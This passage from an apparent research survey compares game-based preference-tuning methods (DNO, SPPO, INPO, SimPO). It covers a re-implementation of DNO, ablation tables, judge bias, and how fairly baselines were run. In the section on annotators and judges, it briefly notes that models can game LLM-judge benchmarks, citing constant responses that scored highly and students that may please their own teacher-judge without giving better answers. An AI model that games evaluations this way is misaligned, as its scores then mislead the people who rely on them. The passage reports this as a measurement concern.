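Tsai and colleagues, then at the chip-design software company Synopsys, rebuilt DNO-Prct from its published description and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. Their paper dates from 2026, but they ran the experiments in the second half of 2024. Training again ran for three rounds on UltraFeedback's prompts, with GPT-4o replacing GPT-4 Turbo as teacher and annotator.

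The team evaluated on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions but used GPT-4o as the judge. The opponents were GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-0613. The scores are therefore not comparable with the public leaderboard or with the AlpacaEval results in earlier sections. In the table, "offline DPO" means DPO on UltraFeedback's existing responses, which came from older models.

| Model | LC, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4o | LC, against GPT-4-0613 | Raw, against GPT-4-0613 | Average length (characters) |
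|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7 | 35.5 | 49.6 | 62.2 | 2,237 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0 | 37.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 2,173 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 61.4 | 68.5 | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 70.2 | 74.6 | 3,786 |
| DNO, round 3, Llama 3.1 70B as annotator | 40.1 | 47.5 | 58.9 | 71.8 | 3,185 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.4 | 39.9 | 55.2 | 67.6 | 1,873 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 18.4 | 18.7 | 1,375 |
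| Offline DPO | 7.1 | 5.9 | 23.3 | 24.6 | 1,465 |
| DNO, round 1 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 33.6 | 35.1 | 2,424 |
| DNO, round 3 | 18.4 | 18.5 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 7,506 |
| DNO, round 3, Mistral Large 2 as annotator | 16.3 | 17.8 | 38.7 | 39.1 | 7,699 |

The recipe also works on models other than the one it was designed on. Llama's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose by 13.6 points, and Mistral's rose by 11.7. The tuned Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one, which is not a statistically significant difference. It also scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama on all four win rates.

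Offline DPO achieved 39% of DNO's LC gain on Llama against GPT-4o, and 82% of it against GPT-4-0613. DNO's additional gain came from a combination of newer teacher answers, GPT-4o's ratings, and fresh responses in every round. Tsai and colleagues say that running offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round, with the same training budget, would separate the effects of these changes, but they did not run this experiment.

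Research on other methods suggests that the fresh responses matter, and its findings do not depend on an equilibrium. Tsai and colleagues cite Yunhao Tang and colleagues (2024), who found that data coverage and quality do not fully explain why online training beats offline training, and who pointed to sampling from the current policy as the deciding factor. They also cite Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), who found that refreshing the samples only every few updates worked about as well as refreshing them every time, and much better than never refreshing them.

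### What the ablations separate

A second set of runs on Llama changed one part of the recipe at a time. The table shows results against GPT-4o.

| Run | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 35.5 | 2,237 |
| Full DNO | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0 | 40.9 | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always treated as the winner | 35.2 | 42.0 | 3,207 |
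| Only pairs that the teacher's answer won | 38.0 | 38.6 | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0 | 41.6 | 2,489 |
| One response per prompt instead of five | 44.9 | 39.7 | 3,251 |

The last row is the most informative about self-play. That run used one response per prompt, so every training pair compared the model's response with GPT-4o's, never with another of its own. It had about a tenth as many training pairs as full DNO, yet its LC win rate was a point higher. Runs with three and seven responses scored 46.0% and 44.2%, so the number of responses made little difference overall.

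Removing the teacher's answers leaves only the model's own responses, which is closer to the self-play in the theory. The LC gain over the starting model then drops from 12.2 points to 5.3, so by this measure the teacher contributes more than the self-play.

Removing the teacher lowers the raw win rate by less than one point, and removing the pairs from earlier rounds hardly lowers it at all. The run without those pairs started from a different checkpoint, however, and compared with a run from the same checkpoint, it lost 9.9 LC points and 3.5 raw points. Most of the 6 to 10 points that these components appear to add to the LC win rate therefore comes from the length correction.

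The length correction reverses the order of two runs whose answers have nearly the same average length. The run where the teacher always wins has the higher raw win rate, but after the correction, the run with one response per prompt is almost 10 points ahead. This can happen because the regression estimates the effect of length separately for each model. If a model's longest answers tend to lose, perhaps because they ramble until they hit the token limit, setting the length term to zero raises its score. In the main Llama run, about 5% of answers reached or nearly reached that limit. Tsai and colleagues say they have not validated the correction for answers this long, so their ablations are weak evidence about which components improve the answers.

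Changing the required rating margin had little effect on the LC win rate. Requiring winners to score at least one point more than losers left 148,764 pairs and gave a win rate of 36.6%. Requiring five points left 1,815 pairs and gave 38.1%. No margin in between did better than 39.0%. The sweep does not establish whether DNO's theoretical argument for large margins holds, because no run used all the pairs and none varied β.

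Each configuration ran only once, and the differences between nominally similar runs are large. With five responses and a margin of two points, DNO scored 45.3% in the main experiment, 43.9% in the ablations and 37.7% in the margin sweep, which used separate scripts and a cap on training steps. That range is about as large as the effects of the ablations. The choice between the two learning rates the team tried mattered just as much, changing the win rate against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points.

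### Annotators and judges

In the main runs, GPT-4o was the teacher, the annotator, the judge and one of the two opponents. Its answer won in 23% to 67% of the new training pairs, depending on the round and the model. A student that learned to write like GPT-4o might get higher scores from GPT-4o without giving better answers.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for supervised fine-tuning. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and trained a separate student on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, with the same three models as judges. Their leakage score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For example, if each judge gives its own student a 62% win rate and the other judge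 gives that student 38%, the average is 50% and the score is 24%.

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These scores are averages over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. The effect was usually larger on Arena-Hard, and it grew with the proportion of the teacher's answers in the training data. Tsai and colleagues quote a score of about 24% for a judge that is also the teacher. This matches the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students, but the average over all six combinations is 15%.

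GPT-4o and Llama could both be biased despite their near-zero scores, because the score depends on the two judges disagreeing and a preference they share cancels out. This makes it harder to interpret the runs in which Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the annotator, which kept 62% of the LC gain but only 45% against GPT-4-0613. GPT-4o may have been the better annotator, or the GPT-4o judge may have favored a student trained on its own ratings. If the two models have similar preferences, changing the annotator would not remove all of the bias.

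With Mistral Large 2 as the annotator, the Mistral student kept 82% of the gain. All of it came in the first of three rounds, when the LC win rate rose from 6.8% to 16.4% and the average answer became six times as long. These results show that the ratings need not come from a proprietary model, but the whole recipe may still depend on one, because Tsai and colleagues have no record of which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs.

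SPPO and INPO are less exposed to this problem because they use no teacher answers and their annotators were smaller, separate models, but they still rely on a language model as the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* reports that constant responses scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Papers in this field most often report these three benchmarks together, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. No one has shown, however, that a preference-trained model exploits them in the same way.

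A stronger teacher can also account for gains credited to the training method. Tsai and colleagues cite Archit Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that much of the improvement credited to reinforcement learning from AI feedback came from using a weaker teacher in the supervised stage than in the feedback stage. Fine-tuning directly on GPT-4's answers did better than the full pipelines they studied. The re-implementation does not control for this, because its supervised baseline learned from UltraFeedback's older responses, while DNO received GPT-4o answers.

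### SimPO, a baseline without a game

A small model can outscore a much larger one on AlpacaEval without any game. SimPO, which Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen published in 2024, trains on a fixed set of pairs with the loss

L(π) = − average of log σ( (β / |y⁺|) · log π(y⁺) − (β / |y⁻|) · log π(y⁻) − γ )

Here |y| is the length of a response in tokens and γ is a target margin. SimPO is similar to DPO, but it has no reference policy and uses the average log-probability per token, which may help on a length-controlled (LC) benchmark. Tsai and colleagues report that SimPO brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to an LC win rate of 44.7% on the public leaderboard, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct has 34.4%.

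From the same starting model, SPPO reached 38.8%, INPO 41.8% and RSPO 43.7% in the papers that introduced or tested them. The annotators and settings differed, so these scores can't be used to rank the algorithms. Nan and colleagues later got 45.8% from INPO, four points more than the INPO paper reported. The starting model, before this training, scored 22.9% in the SPPO paper and 28.6% in Nan and colleagues' paper. These gaps between papers are as large as most of the claimed differences between methods.

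### Head-to-head comparisons

The table combines three comparisons, each made within a single paper, so the methods in each comparison at least share a judge. The first two rows give LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the third gives each method's win rate against COMAL's final model.

| Comparison | Judge | DPO | SimPO | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | GPT-5-mini | 54.4 | 55.2 | SPPO 56.0, INPO 56.1, MNPO 57.3 |
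| Tang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 22.3 | 32.1 | SPPO 28.5, RSPO 35.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Training annotator | 21.4 | 19.5 | Iterative IPO 39.8, INPO 35.8 |

On Gemma, three established methods score within a point of each other: SimPO, which uses no game, and the game-based SPPO and INPO. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a single raw win rate can be as high as about 1.8 points. On academic tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction following, average scores ranged only from 69.6 for SimPO to 71.1 for MNPO, and the model scored 70.3 before preference training.

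On Mistral, SimPO scored 3.6 points higher than SPPO and 3.3 points lower than RSPO. SimPO is not based on a game, while SPPO and RSPO are both versions of self-play that differ only in their regularization.

The COMAL comparison is the most favorable to iterative training. IPO won 21.6% of the time against COMAL after training once on a fixed dataset, and 39.8% when it trained repeatedly on new responses. Switching from iterative IPO to COMAL would bring the win rate to 50%, which is a smaller gain. Repetition and fresh data therefore seem to account for more of the improvement than the convergence fix does, although the iterative runs also had far more training. SimPO, the strongest of the simple methods on AlpacaEval, did worst here, perhaps because the judge was also the annotator whose preferences the iterative methods were trained on.

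In each case, the team proposing a new method also ran or chose the baselines, and used tuning or settings for its own method that the baselines did not get. Tang and colleagues took several baseline results from earlier papers. Wu and colleagues used public code for DPO, SimPO and SPPO and reproduced INPO from its paper. They tuned their own method, MNPO, by searching over six values for each of two checkpoint weights and five values of another parameter.

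The re-implementation of DNO shows that a baseline's results can depend heavily on who runs it. SPPO had raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's LC win rate by 16 points in its original paper. When Tsai and colleagues ran SPPO on Llama 3.1 8B, it ended at 31.3%, just below the starting model, and online DPO ended at 29.9%. They had tuned only the learning rate for these two methods, and they draw no conclusions about either. Researchers promoting a new method could easily have presented the same numbers as evidence that their method was better.

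These three comparisons barely involve cyclic preferences, the main reason for framing preference learning as a game. Only the annotator used for RSPO, PairRM, can produce cycles, and an average benchmark score does not show whether RSPO handled them well.

The comparisons also don't measure the language models' duality gap. Researchers could get a lower bound by freezing the finished policy, training a rival to beat it under the same annotator, and measuring how often the rival wins. Failure to find a winning rival would be weaker evidence, since a better-trained one might succeed.

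### Code and actual use

Public code is available for some of these methods. Wu and colleagues ran their SPPO baseline from its public repository, and Tang and colleagues tested SPPO's published third-round model. Code for RSPO and MNPO is also public, and Zhou and colleagues took Nash-MD-PG from a public library. Tsai and colleagues found no public implementation of DNO-Prct, and no independent re-implementation before their own. A small team could afford their version, which takes about 126,000 GPT-4o calls and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs for three rounds.

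In all of these cases, researchers were using the methods to compare algorithms. This does not establish that any developer has trained a released assistant by solving a preference game. Wu and colleagues name InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini as widely deployed systems produced by RLHF with a reward model.
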